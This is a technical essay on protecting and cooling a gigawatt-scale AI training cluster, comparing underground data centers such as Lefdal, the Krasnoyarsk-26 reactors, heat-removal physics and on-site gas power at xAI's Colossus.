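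Builders could restore some of the protection by covering the hall with spoil, the broken rock that the miners dug out. But spoil weighs about 1.8 tonnes per cubic meter, so a layer 30 meters thick would put 54 tonnes on every square meter of roof, more than a fully loaded truck. The solid rock around a tunnel forms a natural arch that passes most of its weight to either side of the opening. In a pit, the hall's roof and columns would have to carry much more of the load, so the hall would need thick concrete and short spans. Loose spoil also protects less than hard rock, since a penetrator can go several times deeper into it.

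A meter or so of reinforced concrete would be a more realistic roof, and it might stop drones as well as Ukraine's transformer shelters do. But the same roof would also work on level ground, where rain and groundwater drain away more easily. In a deep pit, pumps usually have to run all the time to keep the water out. The governor wants to use this water for cooling, but it would begin to flood the hall if an attacker cut power to the pumps for long enough.

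## Commercial data centers in mines and bunkers

Companies have run data centers in old mines and bunkers for about thirty years. Most of these data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). This saved the owners most of the digging, but the rooms were sized for quarrying stone, storing ammunition or sheltering people.

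| Site | Depth | Floor area | Power in use | Power advertised or planned | Cooling | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | 60 m below sea level | 120,000 m², mostly empty | about 40 MW | 400 MW | Fjord water | AI developers, financial firms, Norwegian state |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania | 67 m | 31,000 m² | – | – | Underground lake | Finance, government, health care |
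| Pionen, Stockholm | 30 m | about 1,100 m² | – | about 1.5 MW | Chillers | Internet hosting, once including WikiLeaks |
| Tencent, Gui'an, Guizhou | Tunnels in a hill | over 30,000 m² | – | Room for 300,000 servers | Outside air | Tencent |
| Intacture, northern Italy | 100 m | – | 0.8 MW | 6 MW | Mine rooms at 12°C | Research and AI development |

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is an exception to Miller's rule because it dug its tunnels to house a data center. They went into trial operation in 2018, with an announced capacity of 300,000 servers. At 300 to 500 watts each, that many servers would draw 90 to 150 MW, well above Lefdal's load, but a half-empty hall would draw much less.

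Intacture shares a working dolomite mine with stores of wine, cheese and apples, but it also needed new excavation. According to ServerNews' *Всё под рукой* (2026), the builders removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock, and the site so far supplies 800 kW, enough for about six of the example cluster's 6,400 racks.

### What the operators offer protection from

Sweden built Pionen in 1943 as a civil defense bunker against Second World War bombing. Bahnhof, the internet provider that now runs it, added backup diesel engines made for German submarines. The company is converting another wartime bunker, under Gothenburg.

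Boyers was a limestone mine from 1902 until the early 1950s and was never a military site. The records company Iron Mountain later turned it into a store for documents and film. Semafor reports that the company now rents out 330,000 square feet of the mine as data center space. Miller gives the mine's temperature as 53 to 55°F (about 12°C), which is ideal for film. The cool rock helps much less with cooling servers, because it absorbs heat slowly and warms up in the process.

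Blast resistance is more plausible at some former military sites. In 1996 the Swiss company Mount10 converted two bunkers at the foot of the Alps that the army had designed for nuclear war. ServerNews refers to them by their nickname, the "Swiss Fort Knox". The Norwegian operator Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store inside a mountain at Rennesøy. DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026) says the mountain offers "strong protection for critical systems" but doesn't specify any weapon it would protect against.

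The certificates that operators do advertise concern reliability. Lefdal and Rennesøy both cite Tier III, a standard from the Uptime Institute, an industry body. It requires enough duplicate equipment that staff can service any part without switching off the computers, and Rittal's *Lefdal Mine* gives the permitted downtime as 1.6 hours a year. An unhardened building with the right pumps and generators could in principle meet the standard.

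Lefdal also advertises natural protection from electromagnetic pulses. Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* calls this protection "complete", which is an overstatement. Rock weakens a pulse before it reaches the servers, but the long power lines outside also pick up the pulse and carry it to the transformers, so the site would still need surge protection where the cables come in.

Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells refuges to wealthy clients, offers data center space 200 feet (61 meters) underground, behind concrete nine feet thick. The most specific estimate of how such a structure would withstand a missile comes from Jonas Mureika, a physicist at Loyola Marymount University. He told Semafor that a direct hit or a strike within about 1,000 feet would damage the structure, but that a missile landing farther away would probably leave it sound. This is one expert's judgment, not a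 test result, and modern missiles land well within 1,000 feet of their targets. The builders Semafor interviewed could not point to a completed data bunker, so such bunkers may not exist yet.

Customers of a commercial bunker can count on protection from thieves, storms and surface fires, and probably from small drones. To assess protection against heavier weapons, the owner of a training cluster would have to commission an analysis of the rock and the entrances. Lefdal is commonly described as "seven hundred meters inside a mountain", which refers to the distance from the entrance. A penetrator coming from above would have to pass through the rock overhead. If the hillside rises at 20°, that rock is about 250 meters thick at 700 meters from the entrance (700 × tan 20°). A gentler slope could leave much less cover.

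### Getting a data center into Lefdal

Lefdal is the best documented of these sites and the one most involved in AI. It is a former mine for olivine, a mineral used in metalworking, on a fjord in western Norway, and it opened as a data center in 2017. *The Norwegian Solution*, a customer presentation by the company's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, shows five levels joined by a two-kilometer spiral road. On Level 3, which holds the present data halls, 14 "streets" branch off a central "avenue". Each street is 13 meters wide, 16 meters high and between 30 and 100 meters long.

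Customers can bring their servers in shipping containers. Rittal, a German manufacturer that owns part of the mine, builds the 40-foot containers at Haiger and can install the hardware there. A truck delivers each container to the mine, where staff move it to an electric vehicle and drive it into position. They then connect power, cooling, network and fire suppression and run an acceptance test. Andersson quotes six to eight weeks for production and transport.

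Larger customers rent a data hall, which Lefdal builds inside a street as a separate structure of up to three stories. Each hall has a capacity of 10 to 15 MW, and customers usually wait about 12 months between signing and moving in, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of an article about a site visit by the trade magazine DatacenterDynamics. Staff currently roll finished racks into the halls. Andersson expects that within three or four years they will have to handle 16-tonne units three meters wide, six meters long and three meters high, so new halls are getting wider doors and stronger floors.

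A road like this could supply a much bigger site. If each truck carried ten racks, the example cluster's 6,400 racks would need 640 trips, or perhaps two months at ten trips a day. The road's vulnerability to attack matters more than how much it can carry. Capacity reports that the mine has one way in and out, whereas Data Centre Solutions' *Intelligent industrialisation of the data centre* reports two points of entry. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists a separate staff entrance with a monorail, which may explain the difference. Staff could leave through that entrance if an attacker blocked the road, but heavy spare parts probably could not come in.

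### Fjord water and the heat exchangers

The fjord outside is about 500 meters deep, and its deep water stays at 8 or 9°C all year. Two separate pipelines, each able to carry the full flow, bring this water to heat exchangers inside the mine. There it absorbs heat through a thin barrier from a closed loop of fresh water that cools the racks, and leaves at about 20°C. The closed loop keeps the seawater away from the servers, which it would corrode. Removing 40 MW of heat at those temperatures takes a little under one cubic meter of seawater per second.

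Level 3 has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, totaling 90 MW. ABB, which supplied electrical equipment, points out that Lefdal does not need powerful pumps to lift the water because the mine lies below sea level. The weight of the water going down one pipe balances that of the water coming back up the other, so the pumps only have to overcome friction. But at 60 meters below sea level, the fjord puts about six atmospheres of pressure on the pipes. If an explosion broke a pipe inside the mine, seawater would pour in until someone closed a valve.

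Lefdal guarantees that the site draws no more than 1.15 times the power its computers use, compared with 1.2 times for the example cluster. At Lefdal's ratio, the example cluster could run about 870 MW of computing equipment on the same gigawatt, instead of 830 MW. BeBeez reports that the halls also support liquid-cooled racks of 300 kW, more than twice the 130 kW assumed for the example cluster.

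A nearby salmon farm plans to use some of the warm water. According to BeBeez, it could reuse 20 to 25% of the heat, so the fjord would remain the main heat sink even if the plan goes ahead. The cooling system is harder to attack than the rows of chillers at Abilene, because most of the equipment is inside the mountain and the intakes are deep under water.

### What remains outside

In 2023 Lefdal connected the mine to the regional 132 kV grid and put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. In Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, Andersson says this was to keep out people and "drones/other unfriendly activity". Three years later, drones cut the power to Amazon's zones in the Gulf. The transformers come in 30 MW modules that give off little heat, and the cables reach them through separate entry points and drilled passages.

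The power lines, hydroelectric plants and wind farm that supply the site are outside the mine, as are its fiber-optic lines. An attacker could cut the lines without touching the mine. Lefdal was still right to put its transformers inside, because a crew can often restring a power line within days, while replacing a transformer takes much longer. During the repair, the site would depend on backup engines, which need fresh air and an outlet for their exhaust wherever the operator keeps them.

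### The AI systems in the mine

Lefdal's load is unusually well documented because the mine's buyers had to notify Norway's competition authority of their purchase. 3i Infrastructure (2026), a London-listed investment company, completed the purchase in August. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026) states that customers have reserved 80 MW, of which about 40 MW is online and the rest is under construction. BeBeez wrote in December 2025 that 80 MW was already "being utilized", apparently counting reserved capacity as capacity in use.

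According to the notification, typical customers include AI developers training large language models, large cloud companies, and the research arms of financial institutions. 3i Infrastructure's *An eye for growth* (2026), an annual report for shareholders, describes the customers as mainly financial institutions and large corporations. A trading firm that trains its own models would fit both descriptions. Neither document names an AI developer or gives the share of the 40 MW used for training.

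Two named customers at the Lefdal mine work on AI. Taiga Cloud rents out computing for generative AI, and Sigma2, the state company that runs Norway's research computing, keeps the national supercomputer, Olivia, in the mine. Olivia has been running since June 2025 and serves climate and health research as well as AI. It has 304 Nvidia GPUs, about one for every 1,300 in the example cluster. According to BeBeez, it uses 219 kW, about half a percent of the capacity Lefdal has online. Mercedes-Benz also has a computing cluster in the mine.

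Even if one customer took over all 40 MW online, it could run only about 19,000 GPUs at Abilene's ratio of power to chips. Several customers share that capacity in separate halls, so no single training run could use all of it.

### Why the load stops at 40 MW

The largest well-documented underground load is 40 MW, or 4% of the example cluster's power draw. It will reach 8% when Lefdal finishes the halls under construction. Tencent's tunnels might reach 15% if they were full of ordinary servers.

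For years Lefdal was short of customers. When an investment fund bought a majority of the company in 2020, Lefdal advertised 200 MW but had 10 MW in operation, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*. All 80 MW is now under contract, and the contracts have about 11 years remaining on average.

Space is not the obstacle either. The mine has about 75 underground halls, and BeBeez reported in March 2026 that the vast majority of its caverns were still empty. At 10 MW per hall, the example cluster's 830 MW of computing equipment would need 83 halls, slightly more than Lefdal has. According to Capacity, the company wants to raise each hall to 30 MW, which would reduce the number needed to 28. The cluster would also need room for more transformers and heat exchangers, but the caverns are already excavated.

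Electricity is much scarcer. Andersson told Capacity that the power supply was the main limit on Lefdal's size. The mine's two grid connections can each grow to 200 MW. Lefdal's building plans reach 400 MW, which would use both connections fully and leave no backup. Keeping one as a backup would limit the site to 200 MW. The example cluster would need all of the region's hydro and wind power, which BeBeez puts at up to 1 GW, and it would need that much even on days without wind. New grid connections are hard to get anywhere in Norway, where 3i Group counts 5,500 MW of data center projects waiting for capacity.

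Cooling has kept pace so far because Lefdal can add heat exchangers in small modules and because a deep fjord absorbs heat far more readily than rock does. No commercial operator has had to remove twenty-five times as much heat from a mountain site, and it is unclear whether one could.

Lefdal's growth is also weak evidence of demand for hardened computing. According to the notification, its customers want scale at a competitive cost, and their listed reasons for choosing it include low rent, cheap renewable energy and good cooling, but not protection from attack. The company is considering new sites that, Andersson says, "aren't necessarily within a mountain".

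## Krasnoyarsk-26 and removing a gigawatt of heat from inside a mountain

The Soviet Union ran three plutonium reactors inside a Siberian mountain, and together they probably gave off several times as much heat as the example cluster would. The plant, code-named Krasnoyarsk-26, is on the east bank of the Yenisei, about 50 km from the city of Krasnoyarsk. These reactors bombard uranium with neutrons to turn some of it into plutonium for weapons, and the reactions release heat that operators have to remove continuously.

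Stalin approved the plant in 1950. *Plant inside the Mountain* (2020), an article from Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, quotes the planners' letter explaining their choice of site. The site was farther from potential enemy air bases than the alternatives, and it allowed for 200 to 230 meters of rock above the tallest buildings. The plant also needed a river, and the planners noted that the Yenisei had enough water.

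### Three reactors under 200 meters of rock

More than 65,000 prisoners began the digging, and some 100,000 military construction workers replaced them in 1953. *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) cites a Russian press report that the builders removed about 7 million cubic meters of rock. The 3,500 rooms held laboratories and a chemical plant that extracted the plutonium, as well as the reactors, so the reactors alone would have needed less excavation. The builders widened the transport and ventilation tunnels in places and put steel barriers behind the wide sections to weaken the shock wave from a nuclear explosion.

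| Reactor | Started | Shut down | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | August 1958 | June 1992 | River water straight through the reactor |
| ADE-1 | July 1961 | September 1992 | River water straight through the reactor |
| ADE-2 | 1963 or 1964 | April 2010 | Closed water loop, cooled by river water |

Rosatom dates the start of ADE-2 to 1964, but *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor* (World Nuclear News) gives December 1963. Either way, all three reactors were in service together for about 28 years.

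The reactors' heat output is less certain. Cochran and colleagues assumed about 2,000 MW per reactor to estimate how much plutonium the plant had made. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) lists the same figure, but it cites the book by Cochran and colleagues among its sources, so it adds little independent support.

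Conservation of energy gives a firmer lower limit on the reactors' output. ADE-2 supplied the plant and the nearby town with 150 to 200 MW of electricity and about 400 MW of heat (350 gigacalories an hour), so it must have produced at least 550 MW. The other two reactors had the same number of fuel channels, 2,832, so the three together very probably exceeded a gigawatt even if the assumption of 2,000 MW per reactor is badly wrong. If that assumption is right, they gave off 6 GW, six times as much as the example cluster.

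### River water in, warm water out

A treatment plant inside the mountain prepared river water for the reactors. AD and ADE-1 used once-through cooling, in which the water flowed through the channels that held the uranium fuel, absorbed its heat and returned directly to the Yenisei. It entered the river 50 to 100 meters from the right bank, a meter below the surface. ADE-2 had a closed loop of water that passed its heat to a separate stream of river water, much as Lefdal's loop passes heat to the fjord.

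Once-through cooling also carried radioactive material into the river. In 1990, surveyors traced it for more than 800 km downstream, and the AD and ADE-1 reactors closed in 1992 because they broke Russian environmental law. A data center would not have this problem, but its owner would still want a closed loop because silt would clog the narrow passages in the metal plates that cool the chips.

The plant's ventilation was enormous and yet did almost nothing to cool the reactors. Fans moved 5.5 million cubic meters of air an hour, or about 1,500 cubic meters a second. The heat that a flow of air or water can carry away is:

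P = ρ × c × Q × ΔT

Here P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of the air or water, c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree, Q is the flow in cubic meters per second and ΔT is the rise in temperature. If the air had warmed by 15°C, it would have removed 1.2 × 1,005 × 1,500 × 15 W ≈ 27 MW, less than half a percent of 6 GW.

The figure for the fans' capacity may be too high. Cochran and colleagues also repeat a claim that the system replaced the air every ten hours, but fans of that capacity would replace 7 million cubic meters in little more than an hour. Rosatom's figure of "several millions of cubic meters" an hour supports the higher flow. If the lower flow is right, the air removed even less heat.

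Krasnoyarsk-26 therefore removed this much heat from inside a mountain for decades, but only with a very large river beside it. The plant also relied on a fossil-fuel power station above ground for backup electricity.

### The warm water in satellite images

In 1989, images from the American Landsat satellite showed two streams of warm water from the plant. The upstream one came from AD and ADE-1, and the downstream one from ADE-2. An analyst could therefore tell, without entering the mountain, that reactors were running there and that they had two separate cooling systems.

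American intelligence had found the plant much earlier by other means. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) traced steam pipes to its tunnel entrances and two power lines to the underground area. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a still earlier report from someone who had worked on the site. The source described a "tremendous heat" rising from an elevator shaft and workers covered in sweat. The first reactor did not start until 1958, so the heat must have come from something else, perhaps construction machinery in badly ventilated rooms.

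Cooling water interested intelligence analysts because a reactor's heat output indicates roughly how much plutonium it makes. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, an analyst recalls expecting aerial photographs to reveal a reactor's water consumption, then finding that they could take months to interpret. The inference would be simpler for a data center because all the electricity it draws becomes heat, so anyone who could measure the flow and temperature of the water it discharges could calculate how much power it uses.

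Zhang and von Hippel considered how an owner might hide such an outflow from a thermal camera on a satellite launched in 1999, which could detect a temperature difference of 0.2°C. Diluting a gigawatt of heat below that threshold would take about 1,200 cubic meters of water per second, and 6 GW would take 7,200. The Yenisei carries at least a few thousand cubic meters per second, so perfect mixing might have concealed even the heat from the three reactors. They suggested releasing the water in the deep part of the river through a long pipe with many holes.

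An ordinary outfall mixes warm water into a river far less well than a perforated pipe does. The radioactivity from Krasnoyarsk-26 stayed concentrated along the right side of the Yenisei for 250 km. An owner who wanted to hide a gigawatt of heat would need both the perforated pipe and one of the world's larger rivers, though newer cameras may detect smaller temperature differences.

### Air, river and sea water

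The example cluster has to get rid of 1,000 MW. If air takes all of it and warms by 15°C, the flow is about 55,000 cubic meters a second, as calculated for the chillers of an above-ground site. Underground, that air has to travel through tunnels, and the area they need is the flow divided by the speed:

A = Q ÷ v = 55,000 ÷ 10 = 5,500 m²

If the air moved at 10 meters per second, a fresh breeze, the cluster would need 55 tunnels to bring it in and another 55 to take it out, each with a cross-section of 100 square meters, about the size of a large road tunnel. If the total pressure drop through the tunnels and radiators were 500 pascals and the fans were 70% efficient, the fans would draw about 40 MW (55,000 m³/s × 500 Pa ÷ 0.7). Doubling the air speed would halve the number of tunnels, but the pressure drop rises with the square of the speed, so the fans would draw about 160 MW.

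Water needs far less room. A cubic meter of it absorbs about 4.18 million joules for each degree it warms, some 3,500 times as much as a cubic meter of air. With a rise of 10°C, the flow is:

Q = 1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 24 m³/s

Sea water gives nearly the same result, because it is slightly denser than fresh water but takes slightly less energy per kilogram to warm. At three meters a second, the flow would fit through a pipe 3.2 meters across. Pumps would need about 6 MW to push it against a resistance equal to a 20-meter lift.

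The table compares the passages for each method, assuming they run 500 meters into the mountain and 500 meters out. The middle row is for cooling towers inside the mountain, where evaporating water lets each cubic meter of air carry more heat.

| What carries the heat | Flow | Speed | Cross-section each way | Rock to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air, warmed by 15°C | 55,000 m³/s | 10 m/s | 5,500 m² | 5.5 million m³ |
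| Moist air from cooling towers | 14,000 m³/s | 10 m/s | 1,400 m² | 1.4 million m³ |
| River or sea water, warmed by 10°C | 24 m³/s | 3 m/s | 8 m² | 8,000 m³ |

Cooling with dry air would require almost four-fifths as much digging for the ducts alone as for the whole of Krasnoyarsk-26. Using water instead would make the ducts a minor part of the digging and give an attacker fewer openings to aim at, though each would matter more.

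If regulators let a one-gigawatt cluster warm the whole river by at most 3°C, the river must carry at least 80 cubic meters a second (1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 3)), even in a dry summer, when rivers are low and already warm. A site on a deep coast, like Lefdal, avoids this problem.

### Evaporation and ponds

An owner without a big river can evaporate water instead, which uses much less of it. Turning a kilogram of warm water into vapor takes about 2.4 million joules. In one day the example cluster produces:

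E = P × t = 1,000,000,000 W × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10¹³ J

Dividing that by 2.4 million gives 36 million kilograms, or about 36,000 cubic meters, of water a day. A town of 120,000 people would use that much at 300 liters per person per day. The river option passes more than 2 million cubic meters a day through the site but returns all of it to the river.

The actual demand could be higher or lower. Some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water, especially in cool weather, which reduces demand. But minerals stay behind when water evaporates, so operators have to drain some of the remaining water and replace it. If they let the minerals build up to four times their original concentration, the towers need a third more water, for a total of 48,000 cubic meters a day.

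Evaporative cooling still needs air to carry the vapor away. If air enters a tower at 20°C and half saturated, and leaves at 30°C and fully saturated, each kilogram absorbs about 61,000 joules, compared with 15,000 for dry air that warms by 15°C. That cuts the required airflow to about 14,000 cubic meters a second, roughly nine times what the fans at Krasnoyarsk-26 moved. The moist exhaust would often form a white plume where it left the mountain, and Zhang and von Hippel show that the plumes of large cooling towers are visible even in satellite images from 1971.

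A cooling pond is simpler. Warm water enters at one end, loses heat to the air and the sky, and returns to the plant from the other end. Zhang and von Hippel estimate the area as:

A = P × ln r ÷ (K × ΔT), with r = (T_d − T_e) ÷ (T_i − T_e)

T_d is the temperature of the water entering the pond, T_i is the temperature of the water returning to the plant, and T_e is the temperature the pond would have without the plant. ΔT is the difference between T_d and T_i. K describes how readily the surface loses heat, and the paper uses 30 watts per square meter per degree. With temperatures of 35, 25 and 20°C, r is 3 and the area is 3.7 square kilometers per gigawatt; the paper notes that handbooks give 2 to 8.

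The pond would therefore be slightly larger than the entire Abilene campus. Bombs could hardly destroy so much water, but the pumps and pipes connecting it to the mountain would be easier to break.

### Why the rock fills up with heat

The mountain itself looks like an obvious heat sink, since it is cool and weighs billions of tonnes. It can absorb heat only once, however. A cubic meter of hard rock takes about 2.2 million joules to warm by one degree. For one day's heat and a rise of 10°C:

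V = 8.64 × 10¹³ ÷ (2,200,000 × 10) ≈ 3.9 million m³

In less than two days, the cluster would warm as much rock as the Soviet builders dug out of Krasnoyarsk-26. In a year, it would warm a cube of rock more than 1.1 km on a side.

Even this calculation flatters the rock, because it assumes that the heat can reach all of it. Heat moves through rock very slowly, traveling only about a third of a meter in the first day. If the walls stay 20°C warmer than the rock behind them, the heat that enters each square meter is:

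q = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)

Here k is the rock's thermal conductivity, about 3 watts per meter per degree for granite, and α is k divided by the 2.2 million joules above. After one day (t = 86,400 seconds), q is about 99 watts per square meter. At that rate, it would take 10 square kilometers of bare wall to absorb a gigawatt, equivalent to a tunnel 40 meters around and 250 km long. After a month, q falls to 18 watts per square meter, and it would take 55 square kilometers.

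Cool rock makes no practical difference to a gigawatt data center, but it can help cool a small one. A room with 10,000 square meters of wall could lose heat to the rock at a rate of nearly a megawatt on the first day, enough to cool a few racks. This is probably why advertisements for small data centers in mines mention cool rock so often.

### A reservoir for one day

If an attack or a breakdown stopped the flow of river water, operators would have to shut down the cluster within about 15 minutes, assuming the cooling loops hold 5,000 cubic meters of water. The cluster would warm that water by almost 3°C a minute.

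A reservoir inside the mountain would give them longer. To absorb a full day's heat while warming by 10°C, it must hold:

V = 8.64 × 10¹³ ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 2.1 million m³

That would fill about a hundred halls the size of the largest at Lefdal, which has 75 halls. If the water can warm by 30°C, say from 10 to 40°C, the volume drops to 690,000 cubic meters, or 33 such halls. The calculation assumes that all the water reaches the final temperature. Because warm water floats on cold, the operators could draw cold water from the bottom and return warm water to the top, but some mixing would still waste part of the capacity.

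Ice would take less space. Melting it and warming the meltwater to 40°C absorbs about 500,000 joules per kilogram, so 170,000 tonnes would absorb a gigawatt for a day. But the owner would have to make the ice in advance and keep it frozen next to a hot machine hall.

A tank of 36,000 cubic meters, less than 2% of the size of the first reservoir, could also supply a day's water for evaporation. But evaporation works only while the towers and their fans are still running, whereas a closed reservoir needs nothing from outside except power for the pumps.

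### Warm-water racks

How much heat a reservoir or river can absorb depends on how hot the coolant is allowed to get. Older data centers blow cool air through their servers, and since air carries heat poorly, it has to be much colder than the chips. In a liquid-cooled rack, heat passes through metal plates on the chips into the water so easily that even fairly warm water keeps the chips within their temperature limits. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks can run on water that enters at 45°C.

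A rack drawing 130 kW needs about three liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Cooling the same rack with air would take more than seven cubic meters a second if the air warms by 15°C, which is a very strong flow for a cabinet with a footprint of half a square meter.

In most climates, water that leaves the racks at 55°C is hotter than the outside air all year, so it can lose its heat through simple radiators, without the refrigeration machines used at Abilene. Omitting those machines saves electricity and leaves less heat to remove.

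Warm coolant also allows the river water or air that carries the heat away to warm up more. River water could enter the heat exchangers at 15°C and leave at 45°C, which would cut the flow from 24 to 8 cubic meters a second. The river would receive the same amount of heat, but the smaller, hotter discharge would do more harm to fish near the outfall and be easier to see from space. If outside air warmed from 25°C to 50°C, the air flow would fall to about 33,000 cubic meters a second, which would still require 3,300 square meters of duct cross-section in each direction.

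Liquid cooling does not reach every component. The network switches, storage and other shared equipment draw about 12% of the IT load, or 100 MW, and cooling them with fans would take about 5,500 cubic meters of air a second. This air can stay inside the mountain, passing over pipes of cool water and returning to the room, so the tunnels to the surface need to bring in only enough fresh air for the staff and any engines.

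Denser racks make the computing hall smaller. If each rack takes up four square meters, including its share of the aisles, and the hall is six meters high, 6,400 racks at 130 kW need about 154,000 cubic meters. At 600 kW per rack, 1,400 racks need 34,000 cubic meters, though wider pipes and heavier power equipment would take up some of the space saved. Each of the denser racks would need 14 liters of water a second instead of three. The cluster would still draw 24 cubic meters a second from the river if the water warmed by 10°C, and its one-day reservoir, even at 690,000 cubic meters, would be twenty times the size of the smaller hall.

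## Colossus and on-site power generation

A data center that generates its own electricity does not depend on public power lines, but it has to remove the power plant's waste heat as well as its own. The largest site to have operated this way is Colossus 2, on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built it to train its chatbot, Grok, and also rents computing capacity there to Anthropic. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026 and briefly called the business SpaceXAI.

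### The turbine yard at Southaven

According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, the older and smaller Colossus 1 had 300 MW of grid power and 198 MW of gas turbines in May 2026, so turbines made up 40% of its supply. Colossus 2 had no utility power. About 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW supplied it from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had bought a former power station. Turbines accounted for 83% of the two sites' combined power capacity.

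Colossus 1 also has 119 large Tesla batteries that can deliver about 120 MW. They add no net energy, since they only store what the turbines or the grid supply. The owner needs them to smooth out sudden swings in demand. Training chips work in step, so when thousands of them pause together, demand can drop by tens of megawatts and then jump back faster than a turbine can follow. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that engineers elsewhere run dummy calculations to keep the load steady, which at gigawatt scale would waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of energy a year.

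xAI chose turbines because utilities had quoted waits of years. Colossus 1 had power about four months after site work began, and the yard at Southaven grew almost as fast. The July figures below come from Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and the others from Cleanview.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | – |
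| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | about 1,300 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

In roughly seven months, xAI added more generating capacity than the example cluster would need. Most of the early units came on trailers.

If Colossus 2 draws 1.2 times its IT load of 946 MW, its turbines must deliver about 1,135 MW. At 35% efficiency, which is typical of small turbines, they would need 7.8 million cubic meters of gas a day. The data center has only a small domestic gas line, so the company burns the gas at Southaven and sends the electricity across the state line.

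This speed depended on a disputed reading of the law. Mississippi's environmental regulator let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. Its complaint, NAACP (2026), covers 27 turbines that xAI installed between August and December 2025. When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown in May, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

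In July the company agreed to remove all the temporary turbines, Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. A permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines will replace them. Regulators approved the plant in March and upheld its permit in November, according to Skidmore (2026) in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

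Skidmore reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public utility, has connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility has not confirmed that figure. If he is right, on-site generation will provide about 55% of the site's power capacity once the permanent plant is finished.

### How many others plan to leave the grid

Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counts 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, or more than 25% of all planned US data center capacity. Most of it may never be built, since 60% is only announced or in early planning. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at Colossus. Worldwide, BloombergNEF found 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating at data centers and 114 GW planned (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost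 On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026).

Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect more than half of new data centers to use on-site power by 2028. S&P Global expects most to move to the grid eventually, because on-site power costs $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice the usual price for large customers. At the on-site price, the example cluster would spend about $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion a year on electricity.

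Owners accept the cost of on-site generation to save time, not to protect themselves from attack. A grid connection in Virginia's main data center district can take seven years.

### What an attacker would aim at instead

A cluster on the public grid depends on substations and power lines that may be hundreds of kilometers away, where its owner cannot guard them. If the cluster has its own gas plant, the owner can put the turbine yard, the exhaust stacks and the short power line to the computing halls inside one defended perimeter, with only the gas pipeline extending outside it.

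The owner also has no backup from other power stations. When one plant on a public grid fails, others make up the difference, but no other plant could have replaced the Southaven yard in the summer of 2026. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes off-grid projects that plan for power 99% or 99.9% of the time, which allows 88 or 9 hours of outage a year, respectively. Adding a grid connection as backup cuts the expected outage to a tenth. An owner worried about attack would therefore want both on-site and grid power, with separate routes into the site.

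A turbine yard is also hard to hide. Cleanview counted the 59 turbines in satellite images from May. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that regulators' emails gave the same number. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that represents the NAACP in the case, published thermal drone footage of turbines running. An attacker could use the same methods to choose targets and check the damage.

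### A gas plant for the example cluster

The turbines at Southaven are small machines that turn somewhat more than a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant reaches about 60% by using the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. For an electrical output P and an efficiency η, the fuel must supply heat F, and the plant gives off waste heat W:

F = P ÷ η and W = F − P

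The table applies these formulas to an output of 1,000 MW, ignoring the power the plant itself uses. The last column is for a nuclear plant, which usually converts about a third of its heat into electricity.

| | Gas, 40% efficient | Gas, 60% efficient | Nuclear, 33% efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from fuel | 2,500 MW | 1,667 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Waste heat from the plant | 1,500 MW | 667 MW | 2,000 MW |
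| Total heat, including the cluster's | 2,500 MW | 1,667 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Gas burned per day | 6 million m³ | 4 million m³ | none |
| Combustion air | 2,100 m³/s | 1,100 m³/s | none |
| River water for the plant, warmed by 10°C | very little | 13 m³/s | 48 m³/s |

The gas figures assume an energy content of 36 million joules per cubic meter. The air figures assume that small turbines take in 2.5 kilograms of air per second per megawatt and that a combined-cycle plant takes in 1.3. Both rates are two to three times what combustion requires because the extra air keeps the turbine blades from overheating.

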